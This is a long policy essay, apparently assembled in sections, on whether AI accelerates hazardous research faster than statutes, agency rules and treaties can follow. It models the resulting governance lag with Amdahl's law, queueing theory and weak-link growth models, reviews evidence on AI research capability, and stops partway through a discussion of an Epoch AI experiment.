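# Why AI Speeds Up Research More Than Lawmaking, and What That Means for New Hazards

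## The claim that AI speeds up research more than lawmaking

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems now do part of the work of scientific research, and several writers on technology policy expect them to speed up research considerably. But legislators still have to read and debate a bill, agencies usually have to hear from the public before they issue a rule, and states have to consent to a treaty before it binds them. Many people conclude that AI will lengthen the delay between the arrival of a dangerous new technology and a law to control it.

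The worry that technology changes faster than the law that governs it is older than AI research tools, and legal scholars call it the pacing problem. For a single hazard, the gap can be measured more exactly as the governance lag, the time between the hazard becoming practicable and a binding rule on it taking effect. A hazard becomes practicable when somebody could produce it with the knowledge and equipment available, which may be years after a theorist first describes it. A rule often takes effect some time after the vote or the signing, and the lag includes that delay. If a suitable rule is already in force when the hazard becomes practicable, there is no lag.

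*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) uses a related term, "governance latency", for the time it takes institutions to become able to deal properly with new "structural misalignments". This term is broader, and the end of the period is much harder to date, because a law has a commencement date but nobody records when an institution becomes able to respond.

The hazards in question lie outside AI itself. AI may help somebody find them, but they remain dangerous even when no AI system is running. Examples are a pathogen that a laboratory could build for the first time, a toxic chemical that no control list names, and a new algorithm that breaks an encryption method.

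### MacAskill and Moorhouse's argument

Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse of the research organisation Forethought give the fullest recent statement of the claim in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025). They ask the reader to imagine every discovery and technology of the years 1925 to 2025 arriving in the decade after 1925. Astronauts reach the moon in mid-1929. The first atomic test comes about 200 days after the discovery of nuclear fission. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev. Politics also runs ten times faster in this version, so the United Nations, the International Monetary Fund, the World Bank, NATO and the forerunner of the European Union all form within eight months.

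MacAskill and Moorhouse then drop the assumption that everything speeds up together, in a passage headed "Asymmetric acceleration". If every process ran faster by the same factor, the same events would simply happen sooner. But human thought, learning and conversation are hard to speed up, and many institutions keep rigid schedules. Speeding up technology alone therefore amounts to slowing down everything else. They imagine a century with the usual amount of technological change, but in which people are awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day, about a tenth of a normal waking day. These people would have less time to understand each development and would feel more pressure to act on it.

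MacAskill and Moorhouse derive the factor of ten from growth in research effort. Human research effort grows by about 4% a year. They estimate that the computing power available for running AI models grows 2.5-fold a year and that the efficiency of running them grows about tenfold. Together these would let the number of AI "researchers" at a given level of ability grow 25-fold a year once AI matches human researchers. In 2025 they thought AI was likely to reach that point within two decades and could possibly do so within one. In their model, a century of progress in a decade needs total research effort to rise about 600-fold over that decade, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find and researchers getting in each other's way. They round this up to 1,000 and multiply by ten to allow for slow experiments and scarce equipment, giving 10,000. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research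 effort rises fivefold a year, or roughly ten million-fold in ten years, which is about a thousand times the increase needed.

The margin is large, but it applies to technology as a whole. Part of their answer to the objection about slow experiments is that overall progress is an average, so a century's worth could come from mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields even if medicine made no progress. That is a fair reply about the average, but it doesn't help much in assessing a single hazard. A new pathogen, for example, needs laboratory work however fast mathematics advances. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect the greatest speed-up in mathematics, computer science and computational biology, and a smaller one in drug development and high-energy physics. A broken encryption method therefore fits their argument better than a pathogen or a chemical does, although their list of destructive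 technologies includes bioweapons, drone swarms, larger nuclear arsenals and atom-by-atom manufacturing but not broken encryption.

They give far less space to the speed of law. Negotiating a treaty or setting up a new institution can take years, they write, and superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, "wouldn't necessarily" make the process much faster. They offer no measured durations. Their most concrete example of a rigid schedule is in a footnote to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. In 2020, advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the announcement of its trial results, possibly because the agency must give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. That notice period would account for only about half of the wait.

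MacAskill and Moorhouse say AI could also make agreement easier. AI negotiators might broker deals that human diplomats miss, and new verification tools might let rival states trust each other's promises. They still think early preparation is needed, because some dangers will arrive before this help does and some opportunities to agree will have closed by then. But their account leaves open how quickly future treaties could be made. Their remark that a technological explosion would intensify the pacing problem "tenfold" follows only if research runs ten times faster and lawmaking does not speed up at all.

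### The pacing problem before AI

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, made an influential version of the argument in 2011 that did not involve AI. He argued that technologies such as genetics, nanotechnology and computing were accelerating while legal institutions were slowing down. Legislatures can deal with only a few issues in a session. They often act only after a disaster, and then may not return to the subject for decades. Courts are designed to follow precedent, and US agencies have to produce more and more analysis before a rule will survive in court, a burden that critics call ossification.

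Marchant also thought that legislators write statutes as if circumstances won't change. In 1990 Congress based a scale of requirements for polluted areas on the federal ozone limit then in force, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to review that limit every five years. The agency changed the limit in 1997, and the scale no longer made sense. His other main example is the Delaney Clause of 1958, which banned any food additive found to cause cancer in animals. Scientists soon came to think that at least half of all chemicals might cause cancer in animals at very high doses. Congress updated the law in 1996.

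These cases are good evidence that legislators are slow to revise statutes, but weaker evidence about new hazards, because both involved an existing law that had become outdated. The Delaney Clause was, if anything, too strict. Marchant based the broader claim mostly on anecdotes and the opinions of specialists in many fields. He conceded that delay can be useful, because a rule written too early can lock in a poor technology and law is partly meant to provide stability. Other scholars dispute the premise that law lags, often because existing law already covers the new technology.

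Marchant thought society could either slow science or improve the legal system's capacity to adapt. Judging from history, he considered the first very unlikely, especially for technologies with economic or military value, so he focused on the second. His proposals included faster rulemaking, statutes that expire unless the legislature renews them, mandatory periodic reviews, and independent bodies with power to adjust policy as a technology develops. In *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem*, he has since recommended soft law for AI, meaning codes, guidelines and standards that no government directly enforces.

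Public demand also contributes to the mismatch. People quickly adopt new tools in their daily lives and then expect better ones, as Adam Thierer argued in an essay for The Bridge (2018). This demand matters less for nerve agents, which almost no one wants, than for the laboratory equipment and software that could help someone make them.

### Recent versions from AI governance

The argument now also appears in reports on governing AI itself. In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write that AI capabilities improve from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. They add that international coordination can require long negotiations among countries with different priorities and values. They also describe an "evidence dilemma": a government that acts early may entrench a bad policy, while one that waits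 for proof may leave people exposed to harm.

Their example of an outdated rule concerns the computing power used to train a model. Some governments use that amount to decide which models need extra safety measures. Developers have since found ways to improve results by using more computing power when the model answers, so the threshold may miss what it was meant to catch. A chemical's molecule, by contrast, stays the same while a legislature debates it, so a late ban still covers the right substance, though chemists may have moved on to a variant by then.

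Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, study what happens as AI takes over AI research and development. They write that it already takes years to work out a technology's effects and how to respond, and that human and institutional responses "may not accelerate" along with AI. They also worry that officials under pressure might act hastily and adopt restrictions that are too broad or unenforceable. However, they note that fast progress could draw political attention and spur reform, and that better forecasting could help institutions adapt. They list whether institutions can keep up as a key uncertainty.

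Expert opinion leans towards the pessimists. In *Governing rapid technological change* (2025), a survey of specialists on European AI policy, 81% thought it likely or very likely that within ten years AI development would outstrip governments' capacity to regulate it. One explanation in the survey was that democracies decide slowly because they consult all the groups affected, a practice many people would defend. A United Nations scientific panel has also warned that present systems of governance were not designed for technology moving this fast (UN News, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the panel, told reporters that AI capabilities are outpacing governments' ability to adapt (GDN Online).

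This agreement is weaker evidence than the number of documents suggests. Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* as well as co-chairing the UN panel, and Chan and colleagues cite both that report and MacAskill and Moorhouse. The agreement is also almost entirely about laws on AI. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (2025) is more relevant to the hazards discussed here. It warns about research on dangerous biological agents and says that traditional governance structures struggle to keep pace with AI-accelerated science. But the governance it describes includes how institutions assess and reward research, which is quite different from binding law. It also suggests that using AI tools in the governance process may help.

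### How a statute, an agency rule and a treaty come into force

A binding rule can take three main forms.

In the United States, a bill becomes a statute after a member of Congress introduces it, a committee examines and amends it, each chamber votes, the two chambers agree on a single text, and the president signs it or Congress overrides a veto. The statute applies from its effective date. Other legislatures follow their own versions of this sequence.

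**Agency rule.** An agency can make binding rules only where a statute gives it the power. In the usual US procedure, notice-and-comment rulemaking, the agency publishes a draft, considers public comments and issues a final rule with an effective date. Opponents may then challenge the rule in court.

To make a **treaty**, states negotiate, adopt and sign a text. Each state then decides whether to ratify it, which means formally consenting to be bound, usually after approval at home. A treaty commonly enters into force, binding the states that have ratified it, only after a set number have done so. Many states must also pass their own statute before the treaty governs people and companies, so one treaty can require the full legislative process in many countries.

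### The argument as premises

Put together, the claim that AI must widen the gap for a new hazard needs all of the following.

1. AI shortens the research that makes the hazard practicable.
2. A binding rule has to pass through human-bound steps, whose length depends on people reading, debating or consenting, or on a fixed calendar.
3. AI shortens lawmaking much less than it shortens the research.
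4. No law already in force covers the hazard.
5. No quicker legal route, such as an agency's existing powers or an emergency order, yields a binding rule in time.
6. Lawmakers would have had a head start on the hazard, and faster research takes some of it away.

Conclusion: the governance lag for that hazard grows.

The conclusion depends on a premise that proponents rarely state, which is that legislators start work before a hazard becomes practicable. Suppose that a rule takes six years to make and that legislators begin when scientists first show a hazard to be possible. If the hazard becomes practicable after five more years of research, the rule comes one year after it. If AI cuts those five years to one, the lag grows to five years. If legislators instead begin only when the hazard becomes practicable, the lag is six years however fast the research was. Faster research could still do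 harm in that case by producing several uncontrolled hazards within the same six years, but it would not lengthen the lag for any one of them.

The premises also differ in how much support they have. Lawmaking procedures plainly include steps that depend on people. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue at length that AI will speed up research, but only briefly that it will not speed up negotiation. Their case does not depend on whether existing law covers a particular chemical or pathogen, which an assessor has to check for each hazard.

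An assessor can sensibly start by modeling how much a whole process speeds up when only some of its steps do, and then estimate how much AI shortens the path to the hazard in question. The next step is to check existing law, because a hazard that it already covers may need no new rule. If there is a gap, the assessor measures how long comparable statutes, rules and treaties have taken and asks what delayed them. Dates alone may not show whether procedure or political disagreement caused a delay, and the difference matters because AI might speed up the drafting of a bill without making its opponents any more likely to vote for it. After these steps, the assessor can judge whether delegation to an expert agency, emergency powers or soft law would be quick enough, and test the whole method on actual cases such as encryption and synthetic DNA.

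## Modelling the gap with Amdahl's law, Baumol's cost disease and weak links

When a tool speeds up only some steps of a process, the whole process speeds up by less, because the other steps take as long as before. The formula for this, Amdahl's law, goes back to 1967, when the computer architect Gene Amdahl argued that extra processors would help less than many people hoped, because they can't speed up the parts of a program that have to run one after another. The same arithmetic applies to a research project or a rulemaking whose steps follow in sequence.

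### Amdahl's law and an invented example

Take a process that lasts for a time T, and suppose a tool makes a share p of that time s times faster. The part that the tool can't help still takes (1 − p)T. The part that it can help now takes pT/s. Amdahl's law gives the speedup S, which is the old time divided by the new time. T appears in both and cancels out:

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

As s grows without limit, p/s approaches zero and S approaches 1/(1 − p). A tool that does half of a job instantly therefore only doubles the speed of the whole job, and one that does 90% instantly makes it ten times faster.

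The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose scientists need 60 months to make a new hazard feasible. AI can make 50 months of that work, perhaps the reading, design, simulation and data analysis, ten times faster. The other ten months go to experiments that nobody can speed up. The research then takes 10 + 5 = 15 months, a speedup of 4.

Suppose also that an agency needs 48 months to make a rule against the hazard. Legal research, drafting, sorting public comments and similar work take up 18 of those months, and AI can make that work ten times faster. The other 30 months go to steps that still move at human speed. The rulemaking shrinks to 30 + 1.8 = 31.8 months, a speedup of about 1.5.

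If the scientists and the agency start on the same day, then without AI the rule takes effect 12 months before the hazard becomes practicable. With AI, it takes effect 16.8 months afterwards, even though AI also speeds up the agency's work.

The size of the lag depends on how much AI speeds up the compressible steps, meaning those it can shorten:

| Speedup of the compressible steps | Research (months) | Rulemaking (months) | When the rule takes effect |
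|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 48 | 12 months before the hazard |
| 1.6 times | 41.25 | 41.25 | Same day |
| 2 times | 35 | 39 | 4 months after |
| 10 times | 15 | 31.8 | 16.8 months after |
| Unlimited | 10 | 30 | 20 months after |

A lag appears once AI makes these steps more than 1.6 times faster, far less than the tenfold acceleration that MacAskill and Moorhouse discuss. The lag can't exceed 20 months, the difference between the 30 months of human-bound lawmaking and the ten months of slow experiments. Going from a tenfold speedup to an unlimited one adds only 3.2 months to the lag, so an assessor with limited time would do better to estimate how much time AI can't cut from research and from lawmaking than to argue about whether it will speed up the rest tenfold or a hundredfold.

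An agency trying to close the gap should likewise focus on the human-bound steps. Once AI has cut the compressible work to 1.8 months, even perfect software could save only another 1.8 months. Cutting six months from the human-bound steps would save more than three times as much.

The result would be different for a hazard whose 60 months of research include 36 months of slow experiments. A tenfold speedup of the rest cuts the research to 38.4 months, and the rule still arrives 6.6 months early. Even with unlimited AI, the agency would finish six months ahead. Judging which of these cases a real hazard resembles requires evidence about actual research speedups and how long real rules take.

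### When the lawmakers start

The example generously assumes that the agency starts work on a rule the day the research project begins, which few agencies do. If an agency instead waits until the hazard is practicable, it has no head start for faster research to shorten, so AI narrows the gap by cutting the agency's lag from 48 months to 31.8.

Both results follow from the general rule that AI lengthens the lag for a single hazard only if it takes more months off the research remaining when lawmakers start than off the lawmaking. In the example, AI shortens the rulemaking by 16.2 months and cuts the research to a quarter of its former length. If the research saving is spread evenly, AI removes three-quarters of whatever research is left when the agency starts. The lag therefore grows if more than 21.6 months of research, measured at the old speed, remain at that point, and shrinks if less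 remains.

The legislatures Marchant described often act only after a disaster, which is too late to meet this condition. The claim that the gap must widen applies best to governments that look ahead.

### A longer queue and an endless one

Faster research may also produce more hazards, so the backlog of hazards without a rule can grow even if a government deals with each one sooner than before. Little's law, a result from queueing theory, relates the size of the backlog to the wait. In a stable queue, the average number of items waiting equals the average arrival rate multiplied by the average wait. The wait includes time spent working on an item, so the queue here contains every practicable hazard that still lacks a rule.

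Suppose that two new hazards become feasible each year, that each needs its own rule, and that lawmakers start on each rule immediately and take four years to finish it. Then 2 × 4 = 8 hazards lack a rule at any given time. Now suppose that AI raises the number of new hazards to eight a year, in line with the fourfold research speedup, and shortens each rulemaking to the 31.8 months of the example, or 2.65 years. Then 8 × 2.65 = 21.2 hazards lack a rule. Each rule arrives about 16 months sooner, but the public faces more than two and a half times as many hazards without a rule.

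Both figures assume that lawmakers finish rules as fast as hazards arrive. In the slower case, they finish two rules a year and have eight in progress. In the faster case, they finish eight a year and have about 21 in progress, which requires much more staff and committee time. Amdahl's law models how long one rule takes and has no term for how many rules an institution can handle at once.

If lawmakers can still handle only eight rules at once, they finish about three a year (8 ÷ 2.65). Eight hazards join the queue each year and only three leave, so the backlog grows from eight to about 58 after ten years, when the newest hazard will wait about 19 years for a rule. After twenty years the backlog is about 108 and the wait about 36 years.

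The gap keeps widening if, over many years, hazards that need a new rule arrive faster than lawmakers can finish rules. Each new hazard then waits longer than the last, without limit. Otherwise, the queue may be long, but it eventually levels off. Faster drafting helps in both cases, as does anything that lets an institution work on more rules at the same time.

A few years of data can make it hard to tell whether a queue is stable or will keep growing. In the simplest model, with one server and random arrivals, the average number of items in the system is u/(1 − u), where u is the share of capacity in use. The average is 4 items at 80% of capacity and 19 at 95%, though both queues are stable. AI might also first find the hazards that scientists were close to finding anyway and then find new ones more slowly, in which case lawmakers would eventually clear the backlog.

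Eight hazards a year may not require eight rules, because one rule on a whole family of chemicals can remove many hazards from the queue at once. An assessor should therefore count only the hazards that existing rules don't cover.

### Baumol's cost disease

Whether lawmaking capacity grows depends partly on where people and money go when some kinds of work become much more productive than others. In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described this using the example of a string quartet. Four musicians take as long to play a piece as they did two centuries ago. Their pay still has to keep up roughly with pay elsewhere, or they would take other jobs, so concerts become more expensive relative to factory goods. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease.

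Coey (2025) gives a simple version. An economy makes only houses and code, using only labour, and people want the two in fixed proportions. Half the workers start in each trade. Coders then become steadily more productive while builders don't. The economy needs fewer and fewer coders, so workers move into building until almost everybody is a builder. Output of both goods approaches twice its original level, and growth falls towards zero, however productive coders become.

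In real economies too, a huge improvement in one technology can raise overall productivity far less. In the San Francisco Fed's recorded talk *AI in Research & Development* (2026), Benjamin Jones of Northwestern University points out that the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown by a factor of about 10^17 over five decades, while average productivity in the economy has roughly tripled. Computers became so cheap that people now spend less on them than on meals out, and restaurants work much as they did 50 years ago. He lists government services among the large activities that have seen no radical improvement. Later in the talk he is more hopeful about services, because AI is a technology for mental work and might make legal briefs and contracts, for example, much cheaper.

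Baumol's argument is about cost, however, and a hearing can become more expensive relative to a computer simulation without lasting a day longer. The argument adds the movement of workers to Amdahl's law. In Coey's economy the slow trade gains workers, which is why output doubles. A legislature can't expand in the same way, because it can hire staff to prepare more hearings, but the same members have to attend them and vote. An agency is more like the building trade, since it can add teams if a legislature funds them, and several teams can work on separate rules at once.

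The cost disease isn't always severe. In *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence*, Filippucci, Gal and Schief (2026) project AI's effects on 65 US industries and find that the Baumol effect stays small if buyers switch readily enough between the products of different sectors, or if workers and capital can move freely. Lawmaking meets both conditions poorly. Cheap software can't substitute for a state's consent to a treaty, and surplus programmers can't be reassigned as members of parliament.

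### Weak links in models of economic growth

Growth economists have used Baumol's idea to model AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, Aghion, Jones and Jones suggest that growth may depend less on what people do well than on "what is essential and yet hard to improve". In one of their examples, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks each year. The automated share of tasks approaches 100%, yet growth stays steady and workers still receive about two-thirds of income, because the few tasks left to them are essential and expensive. The same mechanism can prevent explosive growth when it applies to the production of ideas.

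An essential task that limits total output in this way is called a weak link. Economists also call it an "O-ring", after the rubber seals whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a post about this literature, adds that political change in response to AI can be an O-ring.

The most detailed model is by Charles Jones of Stanford, one of Aghion's co-authors, and his colleague Christopher Tonetti. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, combine the outputs of many tasks, Y₁, Y₂ and so on, into total output Y:

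Y = (Σ Yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below one, every task is essential. If the output of every task but one became infinite, total output would equal the output of the remaining task.

They calculate that if machines became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share c of all costs, output would rise by a factor of (1/(1 − c))^(σ/(1−σ)). When σ is one half, the exponent is 1 and the formula becomes the ceiling in Amdahl's law, with share of cost in place of share of time.

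Benjamin Jones reaches the same conclusion by studying research. His work with Mohammad Ahmadpoor suggests that science and invention follow a harmonic average, which corresponds to σ = ½. He told the San Francisco Fed audience that if AI did half the tasks in cancer research perfectly and at no cost, progress would only double. In the paper behind the talk, *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones (2025) identifies three quantities that determine AI's effect on a field: the share of research tasks that AI performs, its productivity at those tasks and the strength of bottlenecks. The first two correspond to p and s in Amdahl's law. Amdahl's law fixes the third by assuming that the steps follow one another.

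In their March 2026 text, Jones and Tonetti set σ at 0.3, which makes weak links even more restrictive. If software, which makes up 2% of the economy, became infinitely productive, total output would then rise by less than 1%. If the same happened to mental work worth a third of the economy, output would rise by just under a fifth. If people always had to do 5% of tasks, perfectly automating the rest would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people improve at their remaining tasks.

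The full model lets automation feed on itself, because new ideas lead to more automation and more automation leads to new ideas. Jones and Tonetti simulate it in two ways. One treats AI as a continuation of past automation across private business. The other makes machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Charles Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, a set of slides from May, gives newer results than the March text:

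- If AI continues past patterns, annual growth rises from 2.0% to 2.3%, then 2.6% and 3.0% in the course of this century.
- In the faster case, which he calls "Moore's Law Everywhere", growth starts at 4.7% and reaches 7.3% by about 2030 and 13% by 2040.

In the March text, growth in the faster case was just under 10% in 2040, so the figure changed considerably in about a month of revision. The faster case in that text ended with infinite income around 2060, unless people always had to do some essential tasks. In the slower case, whether machines would eventually do every task made no visible difference for about 75 years.

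These simulations rest on some shaky measurement. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT which tasks machines had taken over in each decade, a step they call heroic. From its answers they infer that, in private business, machines' productivity at their tasks has grown at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people's productivity at theirs. If ChatGPT's rate of automation was twice the true one, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. Charles Jones calls his wider essay on AI and growth "inherently speculative" in a passage that Kling (2026) quotes in *AI links, 8/21/2026*.

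### Why slow growth doesn't mean slow hazards

Even if AI barely changes the economy for decades, as in the slower simulation, legislatures may not have decades to prepare. Charles Jones ends his slides by urging people to use the intervening years, but he also warns there that the downside risks could come sooner. In the essay of the same title, he argues that weak links slow the benefits of AI and may speed up the risks. The benefits arrive only after machines have taken over the great majority of essential tasks, whereas damage to a single link can cause harm, for instance if somebody uses an AI that is superhuman at software engineering to hack the financial system or a virology laboratory.

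The argument is sound but incomplete. He doesn't model when the harms would arrive, and hazards have weak links too. A person who wants to make a pathogen has to design it, obtain materials, grow it and keep it alive, and failure at any step ends the project. Amdahl's law applies to that project as much as to a rulemaking, but the chain of steps is far shorter than the one behind a national economy. An AI that removed the last difficult step in making one chemical would greatly affect public safety while barely changing economic growth.

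In the weak-link model, infinitely good software raises output by less than 1%, because software is only 2% of the economy. But the same software might find flaws in the programs that run banks and hospitals, and the model doesn't count the damage that could follow. Coey makes a related point about living standards, warning that low growth doesn't mean an economy has hardly changed. In his two-good economy, growth falls to zero while code becomes almost free.

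Legal protection is on the slow side of Jones's distinction. A ban on a new chemical protects nobody until people have identified the chemical, drafted the rule, won the necessary votes, trained inspectors and caught offenders. Much better drafting helps little if a vote takes two years or there are no inspectors. Weak links can delay the response to a hazard just as they delay economic benefits, and a forecast of modest growth is not evidence that hazards will arrive slowly.

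### Where the models break down

Amdahl's law assumes the steps happen in a fixed order, but an agency can often change that order. Suppose 12 of the 30 human-bound months in the invented example are spent on a review that could run during the public comment period instead of after it. Overlapping the two would cut the rulemaking from 31.8 months to 19.8, and the lag from 16.8 months to 4.8. If the agency also started five months earlier, the rule would be in force just before the hazard became practicable. Alternatively, it might keep the original start date but issue a temporary rule after ten months and take comments later. The temporary rule would then be in place five months before the hazard became practicable.

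Each of these measures has a drawback. A rule written early may name the wrong substance, and the public has less influence over a rule that is already in force. But they shorten the lag more than any further improvement in drafting would, and none of them requires AI.

Researchers can rearrange their work too. If the ten months of slow experiments are five rounds of two months each, a laboratory could run all five at once and finish in two months. The whole research path would then take seven months instead of 15, and the lag would grow to 24.8 months. AI might also predict results well enough to make some rounds unnecessary. Treating the slow part of research as a fixed number is therefore a serious problem, because researchers can run fewer experiments in sequence even if they can't shorten each one.

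People also don't always use faster tools to finish sooner. The computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out in 1988 that people with more computing power often take on larger problems instead. An agency with AI might write a longer impact analysis, and companies might use AI to send it longer objections, so the 18 compressible months might not shrink to 1.8. Scientists might likewise spend the time they save on studying more substances. That would affect the queue more than the lag for any one substance.

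Some critics doubt that the weak links will last. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects that Jones and Tonetti treat innovation as raising productivity across all tasks, when firms would have strong reasons to aim it at the bottlenecks. Their model also does not separately include AI that improves AI, or digital workers that add to the labour supply. Coey concedes that he has suggested changes to the model but has not built a rival.

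The blogger Bayesian Investor goes further and expects general-purpose robots to match a typical human worker around the end of this decade. He predicts growth of at least 30% by 2040, compared with 13% in the faster simulation. He expects the weak links that remain after 2030 to be mostly physical, such as energy supply. In the July 2026 post, he also gives σ as 0.2 instead of the 0.3 in the March text, and argues that its value stops mattering once human labour is no longer the bottleneck.

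These objections are more persuasive for research than for lawmaking. Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep some tasks for decades, including negotiating a delicate business deal. Bayesian Investor thinks AI will be better than people by about 2030 at any of those tasks that growth requires, and he may be right about skill. But a vote in a legislature is slow because only the members can pass a bill, even though an AI might draft a better one than any of them could. Similarly, a treaty binds a state only when that state consents.

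If the critics are right, weak links would disappear from the research side first. In the invented example, robots that ran the experiments ten times faster would cut them from ten months to one, and the research as a whole to six months. With rulemaking still at 31.8 months, the lag would grow from 16.8 months to 25.8.

Coey's other objection, which helps lawmakers more, is that how easily one thing can replace another isn't fixed, because people have a strong incentive to invent substitutes for whatever stays expensive. Baumol's own example was the string quartet, which most people now hear on recordings. A legislature can also look for substitutes for a new statute, for instance by giving an agency standing power to add substances to a control list. Members would still have to debate and vote on that power, but they could do it once, before anyone knew which substances would go on the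 list.

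## Estimating how much AI shortens the path to a new hazard

In the invented example, AI could speed up 50 of the 60 months of research. For a real hazard, an assessor has to estimate such numbers from the work involved. It helps to split the path into five stages: having an idea, designing something from it, testing the design, scaling it up to a useful quantity or reliability, and putting it to use.

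Chan and colleagues similarly divide AI research into choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analysing the results. *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D*, from Epoch AI, a group that studies trends in AI, divides the work of a leading AI company more finely, into six categories and more than sixty tasks. It rates each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The ratings are Epoch's own judgement, but such a long list makes it harder to overlook the tedious tasks, which may take more time than the interesting ones.

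For each stage, the assessor should ask how soon a researcher learns whether an attempt worked, and how much an attempt costs. Quick, cheap feedback helps AI in two ways. First, developers train models by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs, so models improve fastest at work that a computer can check. Second, a trained model can try a thousand answers to find one that works if each check takes a second, whereas it has to be nearly right the first time if each check requires a month-long experiment on mice.

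| Stage | Feedback for a software flaw | Feedback for a chemical or pathogen |
|---|---|---|
| Idea | Minutes, by trying it on the code | Slow, because a computer can rank ideas but rarely confirm them |
| Design | Almost immediate, because faulty code fails when run | Quick predictions, which may be wrong |
| Test | Quick, on a copy of the program | Days to months for each round of laboratory work |
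| Scale-up | Hardly needed, because software copies itself cheaply | Slow, and dependent on materials and equipment |
| Use | Quick, unless owners have repaired their systems | Slow, and dangerous to the person handling it |

### Proofs in mathematics and computer science

A mathematical proof needs hardly any work beyond the idea and the design, and a computer can check it if it is written in a language such as Lean. AI has advanced very quickly in mathematics. On 18 October 2026, models at OpenAI proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem from 1991 about how sharply waves can focus. A Lean version of the proof was ready the next day. OpenAI published both versions a week later, alongside its post *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026).

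Theoretical computer science changed just as abruptly. On 6 October OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely a computer can approximate the best answer to many hard problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction. On 26 October OpenAI released a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption behind many results about which problems are hard. Researchers posted simpler proofs within days, according to Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic, a rival company, published its own refutation and says that an internal version of its Claude model found the central algorithm without human input. In November OpenAI's systems solved what Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved!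 And strongly poly LP!* (2026), calls the two big open problems in optimisation.

AI can produce original ideas very quickly when they are easy to check. But an assessor can't estimate the speedup from a list of solved problems without also knowing how many the models tried and failed to solve. A theorem is also not a hazard in itself. A new algorithm may outperform older ones only on inputs larger than anyone will ever use, and an attack on an encryption method is practical only if someone can run it on a real machine.

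Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found faster progress on three measures, mostly of programming and mathematics, but warned that progress may not have sped up as much on work whose answers are harder to check. It found no acceleration on another test, WeirdML V2, but could have missed one because it had only about a year of earlier data.

### How long a task AI can finish

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks that AI can complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a time horizon as the task length, in hours of a human expert's work, at which an AI agent should succeed with a given reliability. The horizon at 50% reliability was about an hour in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours on new,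 harder tasks with checkable answers, and found that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

A horizon of 27 hours means that somebody can hand over about three working days of well-defined work with an even chance of success. It doesn't mean that research goes 27 times faster. The horizon's level is less certain than its trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in METR's estimates of how long tasks take people. The doubling time moved by less than 10%, but the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would put the newest figure, 27 hours, anywhere between about 12 and 62 hours.

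The same proportional increase in task length can be harder for AI at some lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) used data on 228 tasks and 26 models and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between two-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

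Models do worse when success is a matter of judgement. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar", up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

Results inside companies vary more by task than the headline horizon suggests. OpenAI's agents completed 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours without help, and 79% of checks on training runs. But they failed at 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models (Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*).

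Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared such company data with forecasts that extend METR's trend. For 1 September 2026, he calculated a forecast horizon of 26.7 hours at 80% reliability, 133 times the central estimate of about 12 minutes from OpenAI's internal work. The comparison may exaggerate the gap, because the forecast comes from a separate index of AI ability and some of the workplace tasks may have been impossible, an objection Naam discusses. Even so, assessors should prefer results from real projects to benchmark horizons.

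### Inventing a method and running a whole project

A research project also needs somebody to choose a promising idea and recognise when it has failed. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports an Epoch AI test of whether models could do all of this alone. The researchers gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 3,000 hours each on specialised processors, cut them off from the internet, and asked for a new way to improve a model after its main training. They compared the results with a recent human-invented method that neither model had seen, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes.

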